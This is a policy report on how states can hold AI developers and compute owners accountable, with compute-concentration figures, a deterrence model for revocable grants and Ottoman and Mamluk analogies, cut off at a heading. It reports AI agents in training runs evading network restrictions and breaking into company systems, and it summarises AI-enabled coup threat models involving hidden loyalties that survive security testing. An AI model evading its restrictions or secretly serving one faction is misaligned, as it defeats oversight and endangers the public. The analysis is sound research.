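# Mechanisms for keeping AI developers and compute owners accountable to public authority

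## How control of AI and computing power becomes political leverage

A small number of private companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and a partly overlapping group owns the hardware needed to train them. Governments buy from these companies, regulate them and tax them, and increasingly count on them for economic growth and military strength. States can still hold them accountable by granting and revoking permissions, setting conditions on access to chips, land and electricity, using their influence as customers and shareholders, or building their own computing capacity. Each of these methods also gives officials power, so officials need restraints too.

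Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A compute owner is a company that owns or controls large amounts of compute, whether or not it builds models. Public authority means the lawful institutions of a state (legislature, executive, courts, regulators), not the individuals who hold office, so a company can do what a president wants and still not be accountable to public authority.

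### Who builds the models and who owns the chips

In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five frontier developers use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Google DeepMind used 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs just under 1 million and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million. These are median estimates, and the ranking is uncertain. DeepMind's true figure, for example, could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

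OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to parent companies that own very large numbers of chips. SpaceX runs its own frontier laboratory and now also rents capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. A government that wants to influence a frontier developer through its computing supply will therefore often have to go through another company, which has its own interest in the outcome.

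Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI also found that Google held the most, thanks to chips it designed itself. The five developers' laboratories together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's total at around 20 million in May 2026 and said that OpenAI and Anthropic might raise their share quickly.

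Further up the supply chain, one company dominates each step. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including older types of chip, is lower but reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter, according to TrendForce market research reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Stead and Hobbs also attribute over two-thirds of global AI compute to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's count, in which the top five companies together hold 71% and Meta is among the four largest owners.

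Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market, the business of renting out computing over the internet. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the market's $167.7 billion in revenue, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Only about a third of that market is specific to AI, so the shares are an indirect guide to who controls AI computing. SpaceX/xAI, with 3%, and Anthropic, with 2%, have entered the top ten suppliers, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

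Few newcomers could match the spending. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, made $207 billion in capital investments that quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and their total for 2026 may reach $740 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. In April the four had planned to spend at most $725 billion, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). With this spending, Google, Meta and Amazon together paid out $45.2 billion more cash than they took in during the third quarter. Governments can also reach the money these companies have put into buildings and power connections.

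### Three tests of accountability

Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose a penalty or remove one's powers. This definition gives three tests for a holder, the private party that has a grant, licence, charter or contract from the state: the holder must give information, someone must be able to penalise it, and someone must be able to take the power away.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish answerability from accountability. They argue that a record of who decided what makes a company answerable, but makes nobody accountable unless it can lead to correction, repair or sanction. In most AI laboratories, in their judgement, an outsider can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

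Current rules differ in how many of these tests they meet. The European Union's Digital Services Act meets the tests of information and penalty, because it requires the largest online platforms to undergo outside audits and exposes them to fines of up to 6% of annual turnover (Singh and Reuel, 2025, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*). In 2026 the Trump administration provided for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) points out that the scheme was voluntary and its benchmarking process classified. Because companies may decline to take part, the scheme does not oblige them to explain themselves, even if they cooperate in practice.

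Even a strict duty to inform cannot make a company report what it does not yet understand. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs got round network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Fines are also limited because they leave a company with the same chips, models and customers. A rich enough company can treat a fine as a cost of business, whereas removal changes what the company is able to do.

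### Five routes to leverage

Stead and Hobbs, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, define power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even when others resist. An AI company can gain this power over a government by making itself hard to replace, spending on politics, knowing more than its regulator, threatening to leave or withhold service, or giving a small group the means to seize power.

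Government agencies tend to become dependent on a supplier without anyone deciding that they should. An agency buys a service, its staff build their procedures around it, and the older way of doing the work disappears, until ending the relationship would be worse for the agency than accepting the supplier's terms. Stead and Hobbs warn that whoever controls the AI infrastructure that governments rely on could then dictate terms and resist regulation. Early in 2026, for example, the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked that the company's Claude model take no part in lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Many citizens might side with the company, but a supplier has the same leverage whether its reasons are good or bad.

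Political spending is the most familiar route. Singh and Reuel count AI companies among the most powerful lobbyists, and cite Google and OpenAI, which formally asked the Trump administration to relax copyright restrictions on training data. AI companies also put money into election campaigns. The long-run danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

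AI companies also gain leverage by knowing more about their models than regulators do. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or training method. Singh and Reuel argue that such secrecy makes it harder for any body to hold the company accountable. The gap in knowledge is widest before release, because companies use their newest models internally first, a practice that *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines. A regulator who studies only products on sale is therefore studying older models than the ones companies are using.

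Companies can also threaten to relocate. Singh and Reuel suggest that a country like Singapore, where the technology industry contributed 17.7% of GDP in 2024, could hesitate to impose strict oversight for fear that companies would leave, but none of their case studies shows a government backing down for that reason. Whether a company would have reason to carry out the threat depends on what it would leave behind. A data centre cannot move, while a developer that rents its compute has fewer buildings to abandon but may have signed contracts that run for years. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate of up to $517 billion for the compute agreements that Anthropic entered in the eleven months to August 2026. Withholding a service is quicker than moving and needs no new site, so it is the more plausible threat against a government that already depends on the supplier.

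### AI and the seizure of power

The remaining route is to seize control of the state without bargaining. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to do this, including in an established democracy. They reason that an ordinary coup needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, so it fails if enough of them refuse. They identify three risk factors that would weaken this protection.

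- **AI workforces loyal to one leader.** If AI systems replace soldiers and civil servants and obey the person at the top, nobody remains whose refusal could block an unlawful order. Stead and Hobbs see the same thing happening inside companies, whose leaders have so far had to carry their boards and senior executives with them.
- **Hidden loyalties.** The leaders of an AI project could build systems that secretly serve them. Such a system would pass its security tests, enter military or government service, and act for its real master later. The state would have bought the instrument of its own overthrow.
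- **Exclusive access.** A few people might have sole use of systems that far surpass everyone else's at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion or hacking, and could use the lead to build up power before others were able to respond.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a scenario in which an AI company executive and a handful of trusted researchers get exclusive, unrestricted use of the company's next-generation system, and some of them begin using it to consolidate power.

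Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider heads of state and military officials as well as company leaders. The danger of a loyal AI workforce arises mainly with heads of state and military officials, because they command the armies and ministries in which machines might replace people. This complicates efforts to solve the problem by giving the government more control over AI companies, since a president with full control of a frontier developer could exploit all three risk factors. The argument is a forecast based on what more capable systems would permit, and how far it applies depends on how much of the work of soldiers and officials governments hand over to AI.

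### Where lobbying ends

Most corporate influence, unlike a coup, leaves public institutions able to refuse or reverse it. When Google and OpenAI ask for looser copyright rules, officials can say no, publishers can lobby against them, courts can hear authors' lawsuits, and a later legislature can undo what an earlier one granted. This can remain true even when the lobbying is excessive or corrupt. A company has a more serious kind of leverage when no institution can refuse it without suffering intolerable harm, or when refusal no longer has any effect.

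Stead and Hobbs call a case "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. AI must enable an actor to acquire power, the actor must use it to disempower a majority of people, and the result must be an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". A market share of 83%, or even 90%, partly meets the first condition but is little evidence of the other two.

Ordinary influence can grow by small steps into entrenched power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how companies or countries at the technological frontier could use a temporary lead to shape national and international regulation, and so make the lead permanent. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also expects power gained through AI to reinforce itself, because those who hold it would use it to entrench themselves. It therefore matters a good deal whether a later government could reverse any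 given concession to an AI company. American policy has so far been easy to reverse. The Biden administration adopted export controls on the weights of certain advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training) in January 2025. Chesterman notes that the next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping controls on advanced chips. Companies that a government can regulate in this way are still under state authority, though they may have good reason to care who is in office.

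### States and companies that strengthen each other

In Singh and Reuel's framework, states and AI companies can each strengthen or weaken the other, which gives four combinations, and they find a case for each. They therefore think it is too simple to describe the relationship only as a struggle. The European Union's digital laws weaken companies by raising their costs and threatening fines. Meta weakened states when foreign actors used its platforms to interfere in elections, although Singh and Reuel concede that it is hard to tell deliberate harm from carelessness about how others use a service.

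Singh and Reuel describe cases in which states and AI companies support each other. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, censors its models' output on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, as Chinese rules require, and government services and surveillance systems in China have adopted its technology. In the United States, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety and backed Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure by 2029. Singh and Reuel also list ways a state can put pressure on a company when relations sour: cutting it off from the electricity grid, restricting its supply of semiconductors, and requiring it to use data centres under government control.

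This correction is fair, and it fits the evidence better than the view that companies simply gain the power governments lose. But the framework only sorts cases. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no metric for changes in power on either side, and that the framework leaves out later effects. A company that helps a state with surveillance strengthens that state at first, but over time the state may come to depend on the technology to govern. Another problem is that the framework treats the state as a single actor. DeepSeek's cooperation strengthens China's security services, which is different from strengthening courts or a legislature that could check them. When a government and an AI company strengthen each other, both may become harder for public authority to hold accountable.

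## When the threat of withdrawal keeps a powerful holder obedient

A revocable grant is a right or resource that the state gives on conditions and can take back, such as an operating licence, a supply of electricity or a government contract. The holder obeys because disobedience could lead to withdrawal, which includes suspension and non-renewal as well as revocation. Mamluk and Ottoman rulers used land grants in much the same way to keep soldiers obedient.

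### The holder's calculation

Suppose a company has a grant that earns it money every year, and gets a chance to profit by breaking its conditions. The state might not notice, or might notice and not act, so the company weighs a certain gain now against a possible loss of income later.

Suppose the holder earns *r* a year with the grant. Without it, the holder would earn its outside option, *w* a year. The holder values income next year at a fraction δ of the same income this year. Defiance brings a one-time gain *g*. The state detects defiance with probability *p* and, if it does, withdraws the grant with probability *q*.

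Withdrawal costs the holder *r* − *w* every year from next year onwards. Since δ + δ² + δ³ and so on add up to δ/(1 − δ), the whole loss is worth (*r* − *w*)·δ/(1 − δ) today. The holder suffers it with probability *p*·*q*, so it obeys if

*g* ≤ *p*·*q*·(*r* − *w*)·δ/(1 − δ)

If *r* = 10, *w* = 4, δ = 0.9 and *p*·*q* = 0.5, the holder stands to lose 6 a year, worth 54 today, with probability one half. The threat therefore deters any defiance that would gain the holder up to 27. The same condition applies if the holder can defy every year, because a holder that loses by defying once also loses by defying repeatedly.

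Now suppose *w* rises to 8, perhaps because the company has found foreign customers. The company would then lose only 2 a year from withdrawal. The state is as watchful and resolute as before, but its threat now deters gains only up to 9, two-thirds less than before. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, studied loyalty in a similar repeated game, in which a subordinate's choice of how loyal to be in each period determines the dictator's chance of survival.

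Impatience weakens the threat even more. At δ = 0.5 it deters disobedience only when the gain is at most 3, so a developer that expects to go bankrupt or be overtaken by a competitor within a year or two has little reason to fear losing a grant later. The state can also weaken the threat by leaving the holder too little. If taxes and conditions push *r* down to 5, the limit in the first example falls from 27 to 4.5, because the holder would lose almost nothing if the grant were withdrawn.

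*Contestable Licensing* applies the threat of withdrawal to natural monopolies, industries in which one supplier can serve the whole market most cheaply. A company keeps its licence until a competitor successfully contests it through bidding. The prospect of keeping a profitable licence gives the company a reason to provide good quality, even where the regulator could see poor quality but not prove it in court.

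### Whether the state would carry out the threat

A threat is credible if whoever makes it would have reason to carry it out. By the time the state detects defiance, the harm has happened and withdrawal cannot undo it. A state that thinks ahead will therefore withdraw only if tolerating the defiance would be worse for it than doing without the holder. Tolerating defiance invites further breaches by the same company and encourages others to defy the state. If the state withdraws, it has the trouble of switching and loses whatever value the holder's services had beyond what a substitute can provide.

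The holder cannot know exactly how the state weighs these costs, so *q* is its estimate of the chance that tolerance would be the more expensive choice. Suppose the holder thinks the cost of tolerance is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20, and the state detects defiance with probability 0.8. With the other numbers as in the first example, the results are:

| The state's position | Cost of doing without the holder | *q* | Largest gain deterred |
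|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate dependence | 7.5 | 0.625 | 27 |
| Heavy dependence | 15 | 0.25 | 10.8 |
| A second supplier is ready | 2.5 | 0.875 | 37.8 |

Dependence lowers *q* even if no official ever decides to be lenient. A second supplier that could take over quickly raises *q*, even without taking any business from the first. Public computing capacity can also raise it.

A dispute in 2025 showed the US government's dependence on SpaceX, which owns a frontier AI developer as well as rockets and satellites. When President Trump fell out with the company's founder, Elon Musk, and threatened to cut its federal contracts, Musk posted that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule. According to The Public's Radio's *How the U.S. became highly reliant on Elon Musk*, Dragon was then the only American transport to the International Space Station, and Musk later deleted the post. Scientific American's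 *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs* named two poor substitutes, Russia's Soyuz and Boeing's unreliable Starliner.

The White House then ordered the Defense Department and NASA to examine about $22 billion of SpaceX contracts to prepare for possible retaliation, The Japan Times reported. Senator Warren warned in a letter published by her office (2025) that immediate cancellation could endanger national security. By July officials had concluded that most of the contracts were too important to cut, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025).

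The government still had some leverage. During the review, Pentagon officials also considered giving SpaceX a smaller part in a planned missile defence system. Withholding a new contract disrupts a government less than cancelling one it already relies on, so the company has more reason to take that threat seriously.

For the same reason, a smaller penalty can work better if the holder thinks the state is more likely to impose it. In the case of heavy dependence, suppose the state could suspend part of the grant, so that the holder would lose 3 a year instead of 6, and the holder thought there was a 0.9 chance that it would. The threat would deter disobedience that gained the holder up to about 19, compared with 10.8 for the threat of full withdrawal.

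### Hold-up

Companies often become dependent on a trading partner by investing in the relationship. *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) describes assets that are worth much more inside one relationship than outside it. A supplier may build equipment to one customer's design, put a plant next to the customer, train staff in skills that nobody else needs, or add capacity that only this customer could fill. Once the money is spent, the other side can demand better terms because the investor has no good alternative, a problem economists call hold-up.

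Specialised investment can strengthen or weaken the threat of withdrawal. Williamson (2009) explains in *Transaction Cost Economics* that a contract may attract many bidders at first, but that such investment leaves few realistic ones by the time of renewal. Buyer and supplier then depend on each other. A data centre built for one ministry's secret work would be hard to sell to anyone else, which lowers the company's *w* and strengthens the threat. But the ministry would have nowhere else to run that work, which lowers *q* and weakens the threat. Which effect is larger depends on the contract and can change over its life.

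This was the main objection to the economist Harold Demsetz's influential 1968 proposal that a government need not regulate a monopoly utility if it could award the franchise to whichever company offered the lowest price. As Crocker and Masten recount, Williamson and Victor Goldberg replied that bidding works less well when the buyer also cares about quality and reliability, and that large, specialised investments call for long contracts, which are inevitably incomplete. AI services for government seem to fit the objection better than the proposal, since an agency needs security and reliability and may struggle to specify either in advance.

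Williamson also distinguishes credible threats, which deter, from credible commitments, which make exchange possible. Companies that fear hold-up prefer general-purpose assets, or do not invest at all. A government known for exploiting its suppliers would therefore push them towards assets they can sell or use elsewhere, which would improve their outside options. Audits, agreed ways to settle disputes and hostages (something of value that a party would forfeit by breaking its word) can reassure the investor. Williamson counted more than 800 empirical tests of the wider theory by 2006, and they broadly supported it. However, it began as a theory of contracts between firms, and a state can change the law that governs its contracts.

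### Arbitrary withdrawal

So far an obedient holder has kept its grant. Suppose that each year it also faces a probability *a* of losing the grant for no good reason, whether or not it has obeyed. Its future income from the grant is then less certain, and defiance puts less at risk. The condition for obedience becomes

*g* ≤ *p*·*q*·(*r* − *w*)·δ(1 − *a*)/(1 − δ(1 − *a*))

With *a* = 0.2, the largest gain deterred in the first example falls from 27 to about 7.7, because the holder behaves as if δ had dropped from 0.9 to 0.72. Even a risk of one in twenty cuts the figure to 17.7. A company that expects to lose its grant anyway has less reason to protect it, so unpredictability weakens obedience, though officials may imagine that nervous companies obey more.

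A company may be able to avoid arbitrary withdrawal by flattering an official or funding a campaign, though the formula treats such withdrawal as bad luck. The threat could then make companies quite obedient, but to a person rather than to public authority. The SpaceX review began with a personal quarrel, without any alleged breach of contract, so cancelling the contracts would have taught other companies to stay on good terms with the president.

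A withdrawable grant therefore depends on the state promising both to withdraw it from holders who defy the state and to leave it with those who obey. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) studied why a powerful ruler finds the second kind of promise hard to make. In the model, a ruler needs captains to fight off challengers, who appear at random. The captains fight because they expect an income afterwards, but once the danger has passed, the ruler is tempted to keep the money.

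If each captain deals with the ruler separately and cannot learn how the others fare, the ruler can credibly promise pay to only a small force. The ruler would do better to let the captains meet in a court, because a ruler who cheats one of them then loses the trust of them all. Even a court may not make the ruler's promises credible if it can only refuse to help in the next battle. In Myerson's numerical example, revenue is 90 a year, a challenger comes every five years on average, and rivals have 30 captains each. Keeping the promises is worth at most 108.6 to a ruler at peace. Breaking them all and keeping the full revenue until the next challenger arrives is worth 360, so no captain would believe the promises.

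The ruler's promises to the captains become believable if the court can bring the ruler down at once, because the ruler then gains nothing by cheating. In equilibrium, the ruler pays the captains 83% of the revenue and still benefits, because the ruler has no chance of winning power without them. By the same logic, legal safeguards against arbitrary withdrawal can strengthen a government's control over companies. The English Crown is the usual historical example. The Niskanen Center's *The paradox of power*, drawing on Douglass North and Barry Weingast, describes how the Crown could borrow far more, and far more cheaply, once lenders were certain of repayment.

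Myerson's court doesn't make a ruler accountable to the public, though, because its members are the ruler's own supporters and they protect their own pay. A government that answered only to a circle of AI suppliers would keep its promises to them and could ignore everybody else. Such a check also has a drawback. In *Accessing the State*, Meng argues that institutions constrain autocrats only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers.

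### Holders who could take power

The formula assumes that the state will still be able to withdraw the grant. A holder that seizes power no longer has reason to fear withdrawal. Research on dictators and their armies deals with this danger.

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin offered an explanation of why rulers appoint mediocre deputies. A competent vizier is better at judging the strength of the ruler's enemies, and so knows better when to betray him. A less competent one is more loyal and costs less, although a complete fool would waste resources on harmless enemies. Gehlbach calls this the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies, and is working with two colleagues on a successor in which the agent can try to become the principal. By the same argument, a government choosing AI suppliers would favour a weaker developer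 and accept somewhat worse performance. The argument also exposes a weakness in the formula, which treats *p* and *q* as fixed, because a well-informed company can wait for a moment when detection is unlikely or the government is in no position to act.

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) models a ruler who always wants the most capable general available. Because resources cost money and talent does not, the ruler stays safe by limiting the forces under that general's command rather than by choosing a less capable one. The paper also points out that a general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies.

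Their illustrative values are 1 for ruling and 0.25 for loyal service, with 0.30 subtracted for attempting a coup. If the general's army is four times as strong as the ruler's own guard, a coup succeeds with probability 0.8. If the foreign enemy is as strong as the army, the general has an even chance of surviving the war that follows. A coup is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.10 and loyalty 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the general stays loyal. If the enemy is only a quarter as strong as the army, the chance of survival rises to 0.8. A coup is then worth 0.34 and loyalty 0.20, so the general attempts a coup.

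In the model, a ruler who knows the enemy's strength can always prevent a coup by adjusting the army, though sometimes only by leaving it too weak for the war. Coups happen when the general knows the enemy's strength and the ruler overestimates it. A government that gave a developer exceptional resources to stay ahead of a foreign competitor could make a similar mistake, particularly if it relied on the developer for its estimate of the competitor's strength. The comparison is loose because a developer does not command an army, but developers know more than governments about what AI systems can do.

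### Coalitions and lasting capabilities

The formula also assumes that each holder acts alone. In the table, a second supplier reduced the cost of doing without the first from 15 to 2.5. If both refuse to comply at the same time, the cost returns to at least 15 and *q* to 0.25 or less. This can happen even if the companies don't conspire. For example, two developers that rent computing power from the same owner could both stop work if that owner withheld it. The communication that lets holders resist an arbitrary ruler, as in Myerson's court, also lets them resist a lawful government.

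The state also cannot take back everything that a holder gained from a grant. Cutting off chips and electricity stops a developer from training its next model there, but the developer keeps the weights of the last one, and its staff keep what they have learned. The grant may therefore steadily raise the holder's outside option, *w*. If *w* climbs from 4 to 9 in the first example, the largest gain that the threat can deter falls from 27 to 4.5. A patient company might obey for years while it builds up *w*, and defy the state only when withdrawal no longer hurts much, so its earlier good conduct would be weak evidence of what it will do later.

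## Revocable land grants and dependent soldiers

Few medieval rulers could pay an army in cash, because their taxes came mostly from farming and much of the revenue arrived as grain. A ruler could instead let a soldier collect a village's taxes in return for service. But a soldier who kept this right for life and passed it to his son might become the village's lord, with an income and armed men that the ruler could no longer take away. The Ottoman sultans and the rulers of Egypt tried to grant soldiers this income without letting them become lords.

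### The Ottoman timar

A timar was a grant of tax revenue that the Ottoman sultans gave to cavalrymen, called sipahis, mainly from the fourteenth to the sixteenth century. After conquering a territory, the government sent an administrator and a clerk, who worked with a judge to collect papers on landholding and local taxes. They wrote rules that reconciled local custom with imperial law, then went from village to village, recording in a register the inhabitants, what they produced and how much revenue to expect. The government therefore knew roughly how much revenue a village would produce before granting it to anyone.

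In the early period, someone recommended a candidate to the sultan, who ordered the provincial governor to award him a timar. The candidate then looked for a vacant one. A timar brought in less than 20,000 akçe (a silver coin) a year, and larger grants had other names. The state kept ownership of the land. The sipahi who held a timar could collect certain taxes, supervise farming and arrest wrongdoers, but he could punish them only after a judge's verdict. The state rewarded him for settling empty land and punished him for causing peasants to abandon their fields.

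In return for his timar, the holder went on campaign at his own expense, with his own horse and equipment, and brought armed men, more of them if his income was larger. If he failed to serve for seven years, he lost the timar. This penalty was severe but did not ruin him, because he stayed in the military class and could earn another timar by campaigning again. A son had no right to inherit, but the sultan often gave him a timar if he too would fight, which gave families a reason to remain loyal beyond one lifetime.

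The system needed a steady supply of land. When more soldiers expected timars than there were vacancies, the government divided existing timars and gave sipahis shares in several villages. This also helped the government because no sipahi fully controlled any one place. The sultans conquered new territory too, but every campaign produced more soldiers who expected a reward.

### The iqta and the Mamluks

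Egypt's rulers used a similar grant, the iqta, and in the Mamluk Sultanate (1250–1517) they combined it with a strict rule about who could hold power. A mamluk was a slave soldier, bought abroad as a child and trained as a cavalryman. According to *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (Blaydes 2018), a commander might receive the revenue of one to ten villages, and he typically passed on about two-thirds of it to his soldiers. Most mamluks lived in Cairo while agents managed their villages. The state also moved holders from one plot to another to keep them from forming local ties.

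Mamluks spoke their own language and mostly married slave women from their regions of origin, so they had few connections to Egyptian society. Their sons could not become mamluks. Some joined an auxiliary force, where they waited a long time for less valuable grants, and others became scholars or clerics. A mamluk who lost favour had no family estate to retreat to or local following.

This made him dependent on a particular ruler, which is different from being loyal to the state. The last effective sultan of the previous dynasty, al-Salih, feared his predecessor's slave soldiers and created his own corps. After he died, officers of that corps founded the Mamluk regime, partly because they expected a new ruler to resent their privileges. From then on, sultans usually came from among the mamluks. Having no outside option gives a soldier good reason to obey his patron, but also to seize power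 when the patron dies.

### The European fief and the length of reigns

Western European kings had weaker tax systems. Charlemagne required landholders to supply troops, and later kings relied on mounted warriors, whose horses and armour only the wealthy could afford. Kings gave these warriors land in return for service, and these grants, called fiefs, became hereditary. A lord then had his own income and armed followers, and could refuse the king. Historians dispute how uniform this system was. Susan Reynolds argued in 1994 that later lawyers had largely invented the standard picture of lords, vassals and fiefs.

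*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) found that European kings were more secure than sultans, even though the kings had such powerful subordinates and the sultans had dependent soldiers. It compared how long rulers reigned in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were of similar length in the eighth century, but from about the tenth century European kings began to last longer, partly because they were less likely to be overthrown.

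Blaydes and Chaney argue that European kings had to bargain with the lords who supplied their armies, and that the resulting limits on royal power made politics more stable. A sultan who imported soldiers could ignore local notables, but this left them unable to restrain or defend him. It seems plausible that a limited king gave his lords less cause to rebel, and that his throne was less tempting to seize because a usurper would have to deal with the same lords. Under the Mamluks, whoever won over the soldiers in the capital could take almost everything.

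The main rival explanation is how power passed from one ruler to the next. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and found that kings were much less likely to be deposed where the eldest son inherited. Everyone knew who would come next, so the elite did not need to prepare for a struggle, and a young heir had time to wait. A ruler's brother, the heir in some other states, was often nearly as old as the ruler and had less reason to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell suggest in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* that such rules may help explain the gap between Europe and the Islamic world.

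*Storm from the Steppes* (Smith, 2025) extended the comparison to more than 300 dynasties across Europe and Asia. Rulers averaged just over 15 years in power where sons succeeded fathers, and about 6 years elsewhere. Smith argues that armies of Inner Asian cavalry needed proven adult commanders, and so favoured systems in which rivals fought for the throne. Among dynasties without father-to-son succession, however, rulers who relied on such cavalry lasted about as long as those who did not. This suggests that the length of reigns depended more on the succession rule than on the type of army.

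The argument about lords is harder to apply to China. Wang (2018) compared more than 1,000 monarchs from the years 1000 to 1800 and found that Chinese rulers stayed in power longer than European ones, which the paper attributed to their having more male heirs. Long reigns were evidently possible without a European-style nobility.

But the timing suggests that succession is not the whole explanation. The lengths of reigns in Europe and the Islamic world had already begun to diverge by the year 1000, when only a few states in Iberia passed the crown to the eldest son. The two explanations may also be hard to separate. Smith cites an older theory that vassals began leaving their whole estate to one son to protect it as royal authority collapsed, in which case hereditary fiefs and hereditary crowns have a common origin. There is therefore good evidence that European kings became more secure,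 but weaker evidence that resistance from their lords was the reason. The length of a reign also measures only the ruler's safety, not whether lords or kings answered to anyone else.

### How mamluks turned state land into family property

A mamluk could not leave his position or his iqta to his children, but he could try to leave them land through a religious endowment, or waqf. Islamic law allowed an owner to place property in a waqf and name who would receive its income. Unlike private property, a waqf had some protection from seizure by the state.

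In one method, a holder returned his iqta to the army office and then bought the same land from the state as private property. He then turned it into an endowment, with a judge's consent, and named his descendants as its hereditary administrators. Commanders had the influence to arrange such sales, some judges took money for their help, and religious scholars gained institutions that supported them. By providing for their families this way, the commanders together used up the land whose revenue paid the army.

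Blaydes measured the change with land surveys from 1376 and 1480. Many villages contained several kinds of holding, and the surveys do not record how much land belonged to each. The lower figure in each range therefore counts only villages with a single kind of holding, and the upper figure adds the whole area of the mixed villages.

| Kind of holding | 1376, thousand feddans | 1480, thousand feddans |
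|---|---|---|
| Iqta | 692–834 | 65–823 |
| Religious endowment | 76–143 | 162–806 |
| Sultan's domain | 249–284 | 25–94 |
| Bureau that paid the royal mamluks | 2–4 | 336–394 |

Endowments certainly grew, but possibly by as little as 13%. The amount of iqta land might have collapsed or hardly changed. The sultan's domain shrank by at least 62%, but the bureau that paid the royal mamluks gained more than 330,000 feddans (about 0.64 hectares each), so some land probably moved from one state office to another.

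The histories of individual villages are better evidence. Blaydes traced 503 settlements that were purely iqta in 1376. By 1480, about half had a mixture of iqta and endowment land, and another 18% had endowment land and no iqta. The largest villages were the most likely to become mixed, apparently because influential people could not take a whole valuable village and took parts of many instead.

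Blaydes argues that the loss of revenue left the sultanate more vulnerable to the Ottomans, who conquered it in 1517. Other causes probably contributed. The Black Death had killed much of the population in 1347–48, although that was nearly thirty years before the first survey. Around 1500 the Portuguese opened a sea route to India and broke Egypt's hold on the spice trade. But a smaller tax base would have made any of these shocks harder to survive.

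### How the Ottomans sold the right to withdraw

The timar declined mainly because the government's military needs changed. In 1528 timar holders were still the largest division of the Ottoman army. Firearms then made cavalry less useful, and long wars against the Habsburgs and Iran required a standing army that had to be paid wages. By the early seventeenth century many sipahis paid money instead of serving. When a holder died, the treasury often kept the timar and turned it into a tax farm, whose buyer paid the state for the right to collect taxes and kept the surplus.

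Tax farms at first ran for short terms, so the state could regularly replace the holder. In 1695 the government began to sell them for life, in return for a large payment at the start and smaller ones each year. A treasury at war could raise more money at once by selling the longer term. Suppose a farm yields a profit of 10 a year, and the buyer values each year's income at 0.9 of the previous year's. A three-year farm is then worth 27.1 to the buyer, and a twenty-year farm is worth 87.8, more than three times as much. But once the treasury sold a farm for life, it could not resell it until the holder died.

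Removing a holder also became more expensive. If someone paid for a lifetime's income and lost it after five years, other buyers would see the risk and offer less for the next farm. Sons often took over their fathers' farms by making a new payment. Provincial notables built up estates that their families treated as hereditary, even where the state still legally owned the land. The Mamluk state lost control of land because insiders evaded its rules, whereas the Ottoman government deliberately gave up much of its control to pay for wars.

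### Officials far from home and lords in the capital

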